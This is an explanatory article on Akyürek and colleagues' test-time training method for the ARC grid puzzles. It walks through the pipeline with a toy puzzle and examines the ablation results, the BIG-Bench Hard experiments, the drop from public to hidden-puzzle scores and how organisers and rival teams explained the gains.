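# Akyürek et al.'s paper on test-time training for the ARC puzzles: method, results and reception

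## The ARC puzzles and how the method works

Test-time training (TTT) means updating a model's weights on data made from a test problem just before the model answers it. In November 2024, Ekin Akyürek and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology tried it on the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of coloured-grid puzzles that language models had handled badly for years. Their paper, *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Abstract Reasoning*, reported that a model with eight billion weights solved 53% of ARC's public evaluation puzzles after a few minutes of training on each puzzle's own examples. Combined with a second system that writes programs, the model solved 61.9%.

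The original ARC puzzles are no longer hard for the best models. *PotARCin* (2026), a study of how robustly models grasp ARC rules, describes them as nearly saturated, and the organisers have released two harder successors. The 2024 result is still worth studying because it is unclear what those few minutes of training do. The model may learn a new rule, the training may only bring out knowledge already in the weights, or the procedure may suit this benchmark and little else.

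### The puzzles

The AI researcher François Chollet (2019) built ARC to go with a definition of intelligence. Chollet argued that skill at a fixed task is weak evidence of intelligence, because a developer can bring a system to almost any level of skill with enough training data or built-in knowledge. Chollet proposed to measure how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it knew at the start, how much experience it has had and how hard it is to get from old tasks to new ones. In ARC, the experience is a handful of examples and the skill is the rule behind them. As *PotARCin* explains it, the definition concerns inference within a single puzzle, not slow learning over a long run of tasks.

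Each puzzle has a few demonstration pairs, which are input grids shown with their correct output grids, and one or more test inputs whose outputs the solver must produce. Puzzles have at least two demonstration pairs and a median of three, according to *ARC Prize 2024*, the organisers' report on that year's competition (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025). A grid is a rectangle of at most 30 by 30 cells, each in one of ten colours. People wrote all the puzzles by hand, each with its own logic. The puzzles require only what children know by about the age of four: that objects hold together, what is inside or next to what, and how to count. Two people who tried the private puzzles scored 97% and 98%.

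There are 1,000 puzzles in four sets.

| Set | Puzzles | Who can see them | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public training | 400, easier | Everyone, with answers | Learning the format and the basic concepts |
| Public evaluation | 400, harder | Everyone, with answers | Researchers' own testing |
| Semi-private | 100, harder | Unpublished, but exposed to commercial model interfaces | Scoring systems that call commercial models |
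| Private | 100, harder | Nobody outside the organisers | Scoring self-contained systems offline |

ARC Prize, the organisation behind the competition, gives a total of 800 puzzles on its web page, which matches the combined size of the two public sets alone. Akyürek and colleagues call the public evaluation set the "validation set".

A solver gets two attempts at each test input (Chollet's original rules allowed three), and an attempt counts only if every cell is right. A model can therefore find the correct rule and still fail. If it filled in each cell correctly with probability 0.999, independently of the others, it would get a full 30-by-30 grid right only about 41% of the time. When a puzzle had several test inputs, Akyürek and colleagues mostly counted it as solved only if all of them were solved, though they gave partial credit in their final comparison with other systems.

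### Prompting, transduction and program synthesis

A language model predicts the next piece of text from the text before it. Researchers give it an ARC puzzle by writing each grid as rows of digits, one digit per colour, and placing the demonstration pairs and the test input in the prompt. If the model continues with the correct output grid, it has adapted to the examples without any change to its weights, which researchers call in-context learning. This approach worked poorly on ARC. GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, scored 0% on the public evaluation set, and at the end of 2024 Chollet and colleagues knew of no system that scored above 11% by predicting grids directly with frozen weights.

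Predicting the output grid directly is called transduction. The alternative is program synthesis, or induction, in which the solver looks for a program that turns every demonstration input into its output, then runs that program on the test input. This has a large practical advantage, because the solver can check a program against the demonstration pairs before submitting an answer, which it can't do with a directly predicted grid. In 2024 the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had GPT-4o write thousands of Python programs per puzzle and used the demonstration pairs to choose among them. But in *Don't Throw the Baby Out with the Bathwater*, Cole and Osman (2025) argue that a complete and correct program is usually harder to produce than the answer itself, much as a person can often solve a puzzle faster than write code that solves it. Akyürek and colleagues' own method is transductive, and the program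 writer is used only in the 61.9% result.

### Where test-time training came from

The idea of fitting a model to the question at hand is older than deep learning. In *Local Learning Algorithms*, Bottou and Vapnik (1992) proposed selecting the training examples nearest to a test case, training a model on those alone and using it only for that case. Atkeson (1997), in a survey of such "lazy" methods, explained that they can fit the data near a query and ignore the rest because they delay fitting until they have the query.

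Vladimir Vapnik also developed transductive learning, in which the learner uses the unlabelled test cases during training. Joachims (1999) applied this to sorting documents in *Transductive Inference for Text Classification Using Support Vector Machines*. The classifier set its boundary using both the labelled documents and the unlabelled ones it had to sort. Writers on ARC borrowed the word "transduction" but use it more loosely, for any direct prediction of the output.

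In *Test-Time Training with Self-Supervision for Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2019) applied the approach, under its present name, to neural networks for image recognition. Their network had two output branches that shared lower layers. One branch classified the object in the picture, and the other predicted whether the picture had been rotated by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees. The rotation task needs no human labels, because the program that rotates the picture also records the angle. For each test image, the system adjusted the shared layers by taking ten gradient steps on the rotation task using only that image, classified the image, and then discarded the adjustment. Compared with leaving the same network fixed, this lowered error on all 15 kinds of image corruption in their main test.

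Why should practice at guessing rotations help a network recognise a dog? Sun and colleagues proved a condition for the simple case of smooth, convex losses. One small step on the practice loss $l_s$ is certain to lower the main loss $l_m$ if the two gradients point in sufficiently similar directions:

$$\langle \nabla l_m, \nabla l_s \rangle > \epsilon > 0$$

Their deep networks are not convex, but they behaved in much the same way. Across 75 test sets, the agreement between gradients and the improvement in error had a correlation of 0.93. The method did not help with aeroplanes in video frames, apparently because most of those frames had black margins that showed how the image had been rotated. The practice task has to be hard enough for the network to learn something from it, and what the network learns has to be relevant to the real task.

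Each ARC puzzle comes with solved examples of the task the model must do, which makes unusually good practice material. According to Chollet and colleagues, Jack Cole and Mohamed Osman were the first to exploit this, in 2023. They hid one demonstration pair, treated it as a test question with a known answer, made many recoloured and rotated versions, and briefly retrained the whole model on them. They also had the model answer several transformed copies of the puzzle and took a vote. In their 2024 paper, Akyürek and colleagues used most of the same techniques, but with a different family of models and a more elaborate vote. They also trained a small add-on for each puzzle, whereas Cole and Osman had updated every weight.

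### The pipeline, with a toy puzzle

The invented puzzle below illustrates the steps. It has three demonstration pairs, A, B and C, and its rule is "mirror left to right". The digit 0 stands for the black background.

```
         input      output

A        1 0 0      0 0 1
         0 2 0      0 2 0

B        3 3 0      0 3 3
         0 0 4      4 0 0

C        5 0 0      0 0 5
         5 6 0      0 6 5

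test     0 7 8      ?
         0 0 8
```

The correct answer has 8 7 0 in the top row and 8 0 0 in the bottom row.

Most of the training happens before the model is given this puzzle. Akyürek and colleagues started from Llama, Meta's family of openly available language models, in sizes of one, three and eight billion weights, and fine-tuned them on ARC-like puzzles. They made these puzzles using RE-ARC, Michael Hodel's collection of generator programs, which has one for each of the 400 public training puzzles. Each generator can produce any number of new input-output pairs that follow its puzzle's rule. The team drew two to seven pairs at a time to make about 600,000 practice puzzles, some of them with rotations, recolourings and other changes. They also had GPT-4 and GPT-4o write thousands of new generators, but didn't use these to train the final model because they lowered its accuracy.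 The model produced by this stage is the fine-tuned baseline.

When the system receives the toy puzzle, it hides pair C and keeps A and B as demonstrations, which gives a smaller puzzle with a known answer. It then does the same with A and with B, for a total of three "leave-one-out" tasks. Three is far too few to train on, so the system creates more by augmentation, applying the same transformation to every input and output grid in a task.

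If the original rule is a function $f$ and the transformation is $t$, the transformed pairs follow the rule

$$f' = t \circ f \circ t^{-1}$$

In words: undo the transformation, apply the old rule, then redo the transformation. Sometimes this leaves the rule as it was. Recolour pair A by changing every 1 to 4 and every 2 to 7, and the result is still a left-to-right mirror:

```
4 0 0      0 0 4
0 7 0      0 7 0
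```

A quarter turn clockwise does change the rule. Pair A becomes

```
0 1        0 0
2 0        2 0
0 0        0 1
```

and the output is now the input mirrored top to bottom. Other transformations move the rule further. One entry on the team's list attaches a flipped copy of each grid to its left side. For the toy puzzle this turns mirroring into "swap the left half and the right half". The full list has twenty entries, among them rotations, flips, small shifts and enlargements, and on top of these the system shuffles the colours and the order of the demonstration pairs. It keeps at most 250 practice examples per puzzle.

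The practice set contains a family of related rules, and the model can most reliably tell which one applies from the demonstration pairs in the prompt. Test-time training in this form therefore gives the model practice at in-context learning on puzzles related to the one it has to solve.

The training itself touches only an adapter. Akyürek and colleagues used the LoRA technique, which leaves a weight matrix $W$ of the main model fixed and adds a product of two thin matrices to it, $W + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$. The number $r$ is the rank, here 128, and the scaling constant $\alpha$ is 16. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096, a typical size in the eight-billion model, the adapter has about one million trainable numbers against nearly 17 million in the matrix itself. Every puzzle gets a fresh adapter, so nothing carries over from one puzzle to the next. The loss for a puzzle with practice set $D$ is

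$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\sum_{d\in D}\Big[\sum_{n=2}^{m}\ell\,(y_n\mid x_1,y_1,\dots,x_n;\theta)+\ell\,(y^{*}\mid x_1,y_1,\dots,x_m,y_m,x^{*};\theta)\Big]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the adapter's weights, $(x_n,y_n)$ are the $m$ demonstration pairs left in practice task $d$, and $(x^{*},y^{*})$ is the hidden pair. The term $\ell$ is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives the correct output grid, so it is small when that probability is high. The inner sum starts at the second pair because nobody could infer a rule from $x_1$ alone. For the toy task that hides C, the loss has one term for predicting B's output from pair A and B's input, and another for predicting C's output from pairs A and B and C's input.

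The system goes through the practice set twice and takes one gradient step for every two examples, so a set of 250 examples requires 250 steps.

Once the adapter is trained, the model answers the real question several times. The system presents the puzzle in its original form and in five transformed versions (a quarter turn, a half turn, and flips along the horizontal, the vertical and the diagonal), each with two orderings of the demonstration pairs, which gives twelve predictions. In the quarter-turned version, the toy test input has the rows 0 0, 0 7 and 8 8. A model that has learned the top-to-bottom rule should produce 8 8, 0 7 and 0 0. Turning this grid back gives 8 7 0 over 8 0 0, the correct answer.

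The system then votes in two stages. Within each version of the puzzle, it keeps up to three of the most frequent grids. If there are fewer than three different grids, it builds extra candidates from the most common rows or the most common columns. It then pools the candidates from all versions and submits the two most frequent, breaking ties in favor of the untransformed puzzle. If ten of the twelve toy predictions are correct and the two from the diagonal flip just copy the test input, the correct grid comes from five versions and the copy from one. The system submits both grids, and the puzzle counts as solved. Cole and Osman explain that such votes work because a grid can be wrong in many ways but right in only one, so wrong predictions tend to differ from one another while correct ones match.

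Afterwards the system discards the adapter and starts again from the fine-tuned baseline. With the eight-billion-parameter model, 100 puzzles took about 12 hours on a single Nvidia A100, a data-centre graphics processor, or roughly seven minutes per puzzle.

### Three readings of the gain

Suppose the baseline model fails the toy puzzle but solves it after 250 gradient steps. This could have at least three explanations, which lead to different expectations about other experiments.

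Cole and Osman hold that the model learns something new. They see the trained network as half of a learning system and the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the weights, as the other half. Together, they argue, the two can form abstractions at test time that the network did not have. If so, training should help even on puzzles whose rules resemble nothing in the fine-tuning data, including puzzles the baseline fails however many times it tries. Wrong outputs in the demonstration pairs should eliminate the benefit. A rule learned this way should also carry over to close variants of the puzzle, the kind of reuse *PotARCin* is designed to test.

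The second explanation is elicitation, meaning that test-time training brings out abilities the pretrained model already has. Chollet and colleagues describe it as "shallow recombination" of a vast number of building blocks in the model's weights. On this account, the 250 steps strengthen an existing mirroring operation and weaken its competitors. The correct grid should then occasionally appear among many samples from the baseline, the benefit should shrink as baselines improve, and rules with no precursor in the weights should stay out of reach. A more modest version of this explanation is that test-time training makes the model more precise. Cole and Osman point out that a model can have the right transformation and still get a cell or two wrong, and that test-time training may correct such slips. Under exact-match scoring, these corrections would look like a leap in reasoning even though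 the baseline's failures were near misses.

The gain could also come from benchmark-specific fitting, the worry behind Chollet's remark about buying skill. The pipeline relies on hundreds of thousands of ARC-like puzzles, transformations that make sense for coloured grids, and settings that the team chose using 80 public evaluation puzzles. Chollet and colleagues say that successful test-time training depends heavily on extra ARC-like data. Cole and Osman call extensive training on ARC puzzles indispensable for the best scores, but maintain that it teaches general habits rather than memorised solutions. If fitting explains the gain, scores should fall on hidden puzzles. The gain should also collapse without the ARC-like fine-tuning or the geometric augmentations, and it should be small on tasks where rotation has no meaning, such as questions in plain English.

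These explanations can all be partly true, and fitting may well supply the operations that elicitation draws on. The toy puzzle could not distinguish between them because its rule, plain mirroring, also appears in some of the public training puzzles. The fine-tuned baseline has already been trained on it, so a success after test-time training would be consistent with all three explanations. Puzzles whose rules none of the generators cover are more informative, as are tasks that don't use grids.

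## What the authors' own experiments found and what they claimed

Akyürek, Damani and colleagues (2024) used 80 of the public evaluation puzzles to test which parts of the pipeline mattered, and all 400 for their headline scores. When they revised the paper in March 2025, they renamed it *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning* and added experiments on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks written in plain text.

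### Removing one part at a time

The 80 puzzles came from four difficulty levels, 20 from each. Most of these experiments used the smallest model, with one billion weights. It solved 5 puzzles before test-time training and 29 after. The team then removed or replaced one part of the method at a time.

| Version of the method | Puzzles solved | Share of 80 |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned baseline, no test-time training | 5 | 6.3% |
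| Full method | 29 | 36.3% |
| No loss on the demonstration outputs | 26 | 32.5% |
| One adapter shared by all puzzles | 22 | 27.5% |
| No in-context format | 18 | 22.5% |
| No augmentation | 13 | 16.3% |

In the revised text, the authors write the main result as "5% → 29%", but these are counts of puzzles solved out of 80, not percentages. They describe the fall from 29 to 18 as "an 11-task drop", and 29% of 80 isn't a whole number. The largest model's results also support this, since it went from solving 14 of the same 80 puzzles to solving 36, which is exactly the 17.5% and 45.0% that the authors print on their first page.

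Removing augmentation caused the largest loss, 16 puzzles, which fits the view that the method suits coloured grids in particular. However, it also left the model with only a handful of leave-one-out tasks per puzzle instead of up to 250, so the loss may partly reflect too few training tasks, whatever their kind.

The version without the in-context format trained the model to turn each input into its output with no other pairs in the prompt. This suits augmentation poorly, because a quarter turn can change the rule, as it did for the toy puzzle, and a model that sees a single input can't tell which version of the rule applies. The loss of 11 puzzles supports the idea that test-time training works largely by giving the model practice at inferring a rule from examples.

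The shared adapter solved 22 puzzles, seven fewer than the separate adapters. Akyürek and colleagues suggest that ARC puzzles have such similar formats that their gradients pull a single adapter in conflicting directions. But 22 is still far more than the 5 solved without test-time training, so much of the gain may come from practising on evaluation-style puzzles in general rather than fitting each puzzle's own rule. The experiment can't settle this because the shared practice set included every puzzle's own example pairs.

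Without the demonstration loss, the model solved three fewer puzzles, a difference that could easily be chance. Even if the change lost three puzzles and gained none, chance alone would produce a split that lopsided one time in four, by a sign test. Training the adapter at lower numerical precision also led to three fewer solved puzzles. The authors give no error bars for these counts, and they chose the learning rate and the number of passes on the same 80 puzzles.

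Voting also helped. After test-time training, the one-billion-parameter model solved 22 of the 80 puzzles with two plain predictions, 27 with a single round of voting and 29 with the two-stage vote. Choosing the correct grid whenever it was among the candidates would have solved 32. The two-stage vote therefore missed a correct grid on only three puzzles, while for the other 48 the trained model never produced one.

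### Fine-tuning data and model size

Test-time training helped even when Llama had not first been fine-tuned on ARC-like puzzles, but most of the final score required both. Without that fine-tuning, Llama solved none of the 80 puzzles before test-time training and 9 after it. The fine-tuned baseline solved fewer than 9 without test-time training, and the full method solved 29.

The choice of fine-tuning data affected the scores only once the models had also trained on the test puzzles. The team fine-tuned one model on all its data, another without the geometric transformations and a third without the puzzles whose generators GPT-4 and GPT-4o had written. Each model solved 5 puzzles before test-time training. Afterwards they solved 24, 20 and 29 respectively.

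The language models had written 6,426 puzzle generators, and training without them led to five more solved puzzles. Some of the generated puzzles may have been bad, since the authors show three samples in which they could find no simple rule. Machine-written puzzles aren't necessarily harmful in general, because the model behind the team's best scores was trained almost entirely on such puzzles.

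With test-time training, the model with one billion weights went from solving 5 puzzles to 29, the three-billion model from 11 to 29, and the eight-billion model from 14 to 36. The gains of 24, 18 and 22 puzzles don't show the steady decline with model size that elicitation predicts. The relative improvement does shrink, from about sixfold for the smallest model, which is the figure in the paper's abstract, to about 2.6 times for the other two.

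### The 400 public puzzles

The headline scores combine work from two teams. In *Combining Induction and Transduction for Abstract Reasoning*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2024) built a system known as BARC. They wrote 100 to 160 Python programs by hand, each of which solves one ARC training puzzle and generates new inputs for it. Language models then recombined these programs to create as many as 400,000 new puzzles. Li and colleagues used the puzzles to fine-tune two copies of Llama 3.1, each with eight billion weights, one to predict output grids and the other to write programs.

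Akyürek and colleagues applied their test-time training to their own model and to BARC's grid predictor. In the table, "MIT" stands for their team.

| Fine-tuned grid predictor | Test-time training | Program writer | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIT | None | None | 18.3% |
| MIT | MIT | None | 47.1% |
| BARC | BARC | None | 39.3% |
| BARC | MIT | None | 53.0% |
| BARC | BARC | BARC | 54.4% |
| MIT | MIT | BARC | 58.5% |
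| BARC | MIT | BARC | 61.9% |
| Average person | – | – | 60.2% |

The 53% in the paper's abstract is the score of BARC's model and data combined with MIT's test-time training and voting. With the MIT team's own fine-tuned model, the score is 47.1%. BARC's 39.3% already included a simpler form of test-time training, so the gain from 39.3% to 53.0% measures what the MIT version added: a separate adapter per puzzle, more augmentations and the two-stage vote. The 61.9% system took both its grid predictor and its program writer from BARC, and the MIT procedure added 7.5 points to BARC's own score.

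Two of these numbers are inconsistent in the paper. The best system's score is 62.8% in the revised version's table but remains 61.9% in its text and abstract, a difference of about four puzzles. In the first version's text, the MIT model rises "from 39.3% to 47.1%", but 39.3% is BARC's score. The MIT model's starting score is 18.3% in the table beside that text and in the revised text. Partial credit can change these scores by a few points at most, because only about 19 evaluation puzzles have several test inputs.

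The rise from 18.3% to 47.1% probably has two causes. Akyürek and colleagues applied test-time training and augmented inference together, and they do not state in the main text or appendices that the baseline also used voting. If it did not, some of the 28.8-point gain came from voting. The one-billion-parameter model offers a rough guide. If its baseline also lacked voting, 17 of its 24 additional puzzles came from training and 7 from voting. In the same proportion, about eight points of the large model's gain would come from voting and the rest from training.

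The human figure comes from *H-ARC* by LeGris, Vong and colleagues (2024), who paid online workers to try five puzzles each. About ten people attempted each evaluation puzzle. On average they solved 47.8% on the first attempt, 60.2% within two and 64.2% within three. Many participants dropped out, so the two-attempt average could be anywhere from 52.4% to 65.4%, depending on how they would have done on the puzzles they skipped. A score of 61.9% is level with that average. The 97.8% that Akyürek and colleagues list as "Best Human" is the share of puzzles that at least one participant solved, not one person's score.

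### Overlap with program synthesis

BARC has two models, one that writes programs and one that predicts the output grid directly. Li and colleagues had found that the two solved largely different puzzles, even though both had started from the same Llama model and been trained on the same problems. This remained true when they retrained the models with different random seeds. Writing programs worked better for exact computation and for combining several concepts, while direct prediction worked better for fuzzier, perceptual rules. The direct-prediction model solved only 42.2% of the puzzles that the program-writing model solved.

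MIT's test-time training raised this share to 73.5%. Akyürek and colleagues take this as a sign that the model had become better at learning "systematic reasoning patterns similar to those captured by program synthesis models".

Part of the rise is automatic, since a model that solves more puzzles will share more of them with any other solver. But if the two models' successes were unrelated, a predictor that solves 53.0% of all puzzles would solve about 53.0% of those the program writer solves, and it actually solves 73.5%. Before test-time training it solved 42.2% of them, close to its overall 39.3%, assuming that both figures describe the same model. So the additional puzzles seem to be disproportionately ones the program writer also solves.

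The growth in overlap may have a more modest explanation than a new way of reasoning. Puzzles that suit programs require exact answers, so the overlap would grow if test-time training mostly corrected the small slips that Cole and Osman describe. Counting the cells the baseline got wrong on the newly solved puzzles would help test this explanation, but the team published no such analysis.

Matching answers are weak evidence that two systems use the same method. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025) makes this point about ARC-style tests in general, objecting that most AI studies report accuracy and assume it is a good proxy for underlying competence. The overlap is also incomplete, because the program writer still solved many puzzles that the trained predictor missed, so adding it raised the score from 53.0% to 61.9%.

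### BIG-Bench Hard

For the experiments on BIG-Bench Hard, Akyürek and colleagues removed most of the ARC-specific parts of the method, including the rotations, recolourings and final vote. The benchmark has 27 tasks, such as closing a sequence of brackets, putting adjectives in the right order or working out whether a logical expression is true. The researchers used the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 with no preliminary fine-tuning. For each task, they gave the model ten solved examples, trained an adapter on leave-one-out versions of those examples in 40 random orders, and tested it on the remaining questions, usually 240.

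Average accuracy was 40.9% with no examples, 50.5% with the ten examples in the prompt and 57.8% after test-time training. Each figure is an average over five random choices of examples. The standard errors for the last two are about 0.2 points, so the 7.3-point gain is too large to be noise. This comparison also isolates the effect of test-time training better than the one on ARC, because the last two conditions differ only in the weight update.

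The in-context format was again essential, since training directly on single question-answer pairs gave 51.5%, barely more than prompting. A shared adapter, which had lowered accuracy on ARC, raised it to 59.8% here. The authors' explanation is that plain-text instructions make the tasks easy to tell apart and that some tasks help each other.

The gains were very uneven.

| Task | No examples | Ten examples in the prompt | Test-time training |
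|---|---|---|---|
| Temporal Sequences | 93.2% | 37.0% | 99.3% |
| Dyck Languages (closing brackets) | 3.6% | 18.5% | 68.8% |
| Ruin Names (humorous misspellings) | 53.6% | 60.5% | 81.9% |
| Movie Recommendation | 53.2% | 69.5% | 86.7% |
| Hyperbaton (adjective order) | 58.0% | 63.8% | 78.7% |
| Multistep Arithmetic | 0.8% | 2.8% | 2.5% |
| Boolean Expressions | 71.0% | 85.7% | 80.1% |
| All 27 tasks | 40.9% | 50.5% | 57.8% |

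Two tasks, Temporal Sequences and Dyck Languages, account for more than half of the average gain. The other 25 tasks improved by about 3.3 points on average, and 13 of those changed by less than two points.

Temporal Sequences had the largest gain from test-time training, but the gain mostly reversed a drop caused by putting examples in the prompt. The model answered 93.2% of the questions correctly with no examples and 37.0% with them. Since it could already do the task, test-time training seems to have elicited an existing ability rather than taught a new one.

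Dyck Languages is a better candidate for new learning, since the model did poorly on it both with and without examples. Still, a model trained on a lot of code has already seen brackets close many times. Training directly on single input-output pairs left the model at 2.7%, so the improvement depended on practice at using the examples.

Accuracy on Boolean Expressions fell by more than five points (the paper has 80.4% in its text and 80.1% in its charts). Akyürek and colleagues hypothesize that the task needs step-by-step computation, which a model that answers directly can't carry out, and that the model's pretraining data probably included such expressions. The flat result on Multistep Arithmetic fits the first explanation. The authors describe the reason for the differences between tasks as an open question.

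The 7.3-point gain on BIG-Bench Hard is evidence against a purely ARC-specific explanation, under which text tasks should improve little or not at all. It doesn't show that the much larger gain on ARC would remain without the initial fine-tuning. In the closest experiment, a one-billion-parameter model without that fine-tuning solved 9 of 80 puzzles. The gain also doesn't show whether test-time training teaches new skills or elicits existing ones, because BIG-Bench Hard is public and many of its tasks draw on ordinary language and code.

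### How the claims changed

In the first version of their paper, Akyürek and colleagues addressed the debate about how to solve ARC, concluding that explicit symbolic search is not the only way to improve abstract reasoning in language models. The scores of 47.1% and 53.0% support this in a narrow sense, because neither system searches for a program when it answers a puzzle.

Training the grid predictors had nonetheless relied heavily on programs. Hand-written generators produced the MIT model's fine-tuning puzzles, and Li and colleagues describe their grid predictor as a network implicitly taught to imitate code. The best result also required a program-writing model at test time. Chollet and colleagues observed that all the top ARC scores at the end of 2024 came from combining grid prediction with program writing, and the best entries using only one approach reached only about 40%.

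Akyürek, Damani and colleagues (2025) dropped the remark about symbolic search from the abstract they published at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference. They concluded instead that their findings "highlight the limitations of in-context learning for novel tasks". The BIG-Bench Hard results support this better than the ARC results do, because the prompted and trained models produced their BIG-Bench Hard answers in the same way. But tasks like closing brackets are harder to call "novel". The limitations were also found in fairly small models that answer without writing out any reasoning. The revised paper's own table lists OpenAI's o3, which reasons at length before it answers, at 82.8% on the public ARC puzzles.

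The claims made to general readers were bolder. A lay summary of *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning* cites "up to six times better accuracy on ARC", which is the ratio for the smallest model. In the MIT news article *Study could lead to LLMs that are better at complex reasoning* (2025), Akyürek called test-time training "genuine learning", something that models can't do on their own after release. His co-author Mehul Damani said more cautiously that updating the weights "might develop a new skill in the model". Akyürek's doctoral thesis, *Inference-Time Learning Algorithms of Language Models* (2025), claims only "significant improvements over standard few-shot learning" on abstract reasoning tasks.

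The claim of "genuine learning" is true if it means that the weights change in response to examples and the answers improve. The data don't establish the stronger claim that the model gains a skill it lacked. Akyürek et al. did not test whether an adapter trained on one puzzle helps with a close variant. They also measured how often a correct grid appeared among the candidates after test-time training, but not before it. Without the same count for the baseline, drawn from many samples, nobody can tell how many of the newly solved puzzles the baseline could already have solved.

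## Results on hidden puzzles and the judgement of organisers and rivals

If the gain came from fitting the public benchmark, scores should fall on unpublished puzzles. In late 2024 the MIT team and the Cornell-led team behind BARC submitted a joint system to ARC Prize, which ran it on the 100 semi-private puzzles. The system combined BARC's grid predictor and program writer with MIT's test-time training. It scored 62.8% on the public evaluation set and 47.5% on the semi-private set.

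### The size of the drop

Chance is an unlikely explanation. With 400 public and 100 semi-private puzzles, the standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.628\times 0.372}{400}+\frac{0.475\times 0.525}{100}}\approx 0.055$$

or about 5.5 points, which makes the gap of 15.3 points about 2.8 standard errors. If the system were equally good at both sets, a gap at least this wide in either direction would turn up about once in 170 tries. With the 61.9% from the paper's text in place of 62.8%, it would turn up about once in 100.

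ARC Prize listed public scores beside semi-private ones to catch overfitting, and Chollet and colleagues consider an entry overfit if the two scores differ by more than ten points. By that rule the joint entry was overfit, but the organisers did not say so in their report or in their posts about the results. When ARC Prize (2024) announced the winners, it printed the entry's two scores side by side without comment. In ARC Prize's *2024 Progress on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), the organisers paired the 47.5% with a public score of 53%. The 53% belongs to the grid predictor alone, so a reader comparing the two numbers would see a gap of only 5.5 points.

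Most other systems' scores fell less between the public and semi-private sets. Jeremy Berman, a startup founder, had Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet write Python functions, tested them on each puzzle's demonstration pairs and had the model revise the best ones, producing up to 500 functions per puzzle. Greenblatt's program-writing system did slightly better on the semi-private set. The score of OpenAI's o3 fell by about seven points, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024).

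The ARChitects, who won the 2024 competition, are the closest comparison. They also retrained a grid predictor on each puzzle. Their score fell even further on hidden puzzles, although their hidden puzzles came from the private set.

| System | Retrains on each puzzle | Public | Hidden | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIT and Cornell | Yes | 62.8% | 47.5% | 15.3 |
| ARChitects | Yes | 72.5% (100 puzzles) | 53.5% (private) | 19.0 |
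| Berman | No | 58.5% | 53.6% | 4.9 |
| Greenblatt | No | 42% | 43% | −1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted | No | 21% | 14% | 7 |
| OpenAI o3, lower compute | Apparently not | 82.8% | 75.7% | 7.1 |

The two systems that retrained on each puzzle had the largest drops, but two cases are too few to establish a pattern. The ARChitects also faced tight computing limits on the private set, where the competition allowed 12 hours on one ageing graphics processor. Such limits don't explain the joint entry's drop, because the organisers allowed entrants on its leaderboard about 1,000 times as much computing.

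### Leakage, tuning and harder puzzles

Akyürek and colleagues acknowledge that their public scores might be too high, because they chose their settings on 80 public evaluation puzzles and because Llama's pretraining data may have included the public puzzles.

Tuning on the 80 puzzles probably added little. The team's eight-billion-parameter model solved 45.0% of those puzzles and 47.1% of all 400, so it did no better on the ones used for tuning. The comparison is imperfect because the 80 puzzles may be harder than the rest, and settings that suit the public set's general style would raise the score on all 400.

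Simple memorisation is also a poor explanation, because Llama solved none of the 80 puzzles without ARC-like fine-tuning or test-time training. The model may still have held weak traces of the answers, which training on a puzzle then strengthened. Akyürek and colleagues did not test for this.

Another possible source of leakage, the MIT team's puzzle descriptions, can't explain the 62.8%. To guide GPT-4 and GPT-4o in writing new puzzle generators, the team had a language model describe existing puzzles. According to the paper's appendix, these included validation puzzles, so synthetic puzzles based on the descriptions might resemble the test. But the team left the machine-written generators out of its final model, and the joint entry used BARC's models, which Li and colleagues had trained on their own data.

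BARC's 400,000 synthetic puzzles raise a related concern. In *Product of Experts with LLMs*, the ARChitects (Franzen, Disselhoff and Hartmann, 2025) warn of "conceptual leakage", where training puzzles happen to share an idea with a test puzzle, making it much easier than intended. To limit this, they trained only on RE-ARC, which adds no new rules. Their score still fell by 19 points on the private set, so a large gap can arise without BARC-style data. Shared ideas should also help with public and hidden puzzles alike, unless the models that wrote the synthetic puzzles had seen the public evaluation set.

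Ouellette (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization in the ARC-AGI Domain*, argues that these overlaps make it impossible to know whether the public puzzles were new to the model, and that Akyürek and colleagues therefore can't conclude that their method generalises to structurally novel tasks. This objection is fair for the public scores. It applies less to the semi-private score, since those puzzles weren't online, but a hidden puzzle can still have a familiar rule. Chollet and colleagues found that the entries in the 2020 competition had together solved 49% of the private puzzles, all with some form of brute-force program search, although the best single entry reached only 20%. Many hidden puzzles may therefore need little abstraction, so a score of 47.5% is weak evidence of abstraction.

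The semi-private puzzles may also be harder. Akyürek and colleagues suggest "more significant distribution shifts" in that set as a reason for the decline. Chollet and colleagues cite anecdotal evidence that the evaluation sets differ in how hard people find them, and Cole and Osman describe the private set as harder than the public one.

Harder puzzles should lower every system's score, so the other entries give a rough estimate of the effect. Odds are a better comparison than points because the same increase in difficulty lowers a score by more points in the middle of the scale than near the ends. On the public set o3 solved 4.8 puzzles for each one it failed, and on the semi-private set it solved 3.1. The same proportional fall in odds would lower a score of 62.8% to about 52%. Berman's smaller fall would lower it to 58%, and Greenblatt's results imply no fall at all. By these estimates,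 difficulty accounts for between zero and about 11 of the 15.3 points.

The range is wide because each estimate relies on only 100 semi-private puzzles. Difficulty probably explains part of the gap, and fitting to the public set may explain much of the rest. Separating the two effects would require each system's results on the individual hidden puzzles.

### How the organisers and rival teams explained the gains

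The organisers gave the MIT paper second prize, worth $20,000, in their 2024 paper awards. First prize went to Li and colleagues. The awards were for new ideas regardless of score, so the prize doesn't mean the organisers thought the gap was harmless.

Chollet and colleagues see test-time training as a relative of program search. Program search builds long combinations from a small set of simple operations, which they call deep recombination, whereas test-time training makes shallow combinations of the many operations stored in a pretrained model. This view is close to saying that test-time training elicits abilities the model already has, although the organisers regard the result as a new model adapted to the puzzle.

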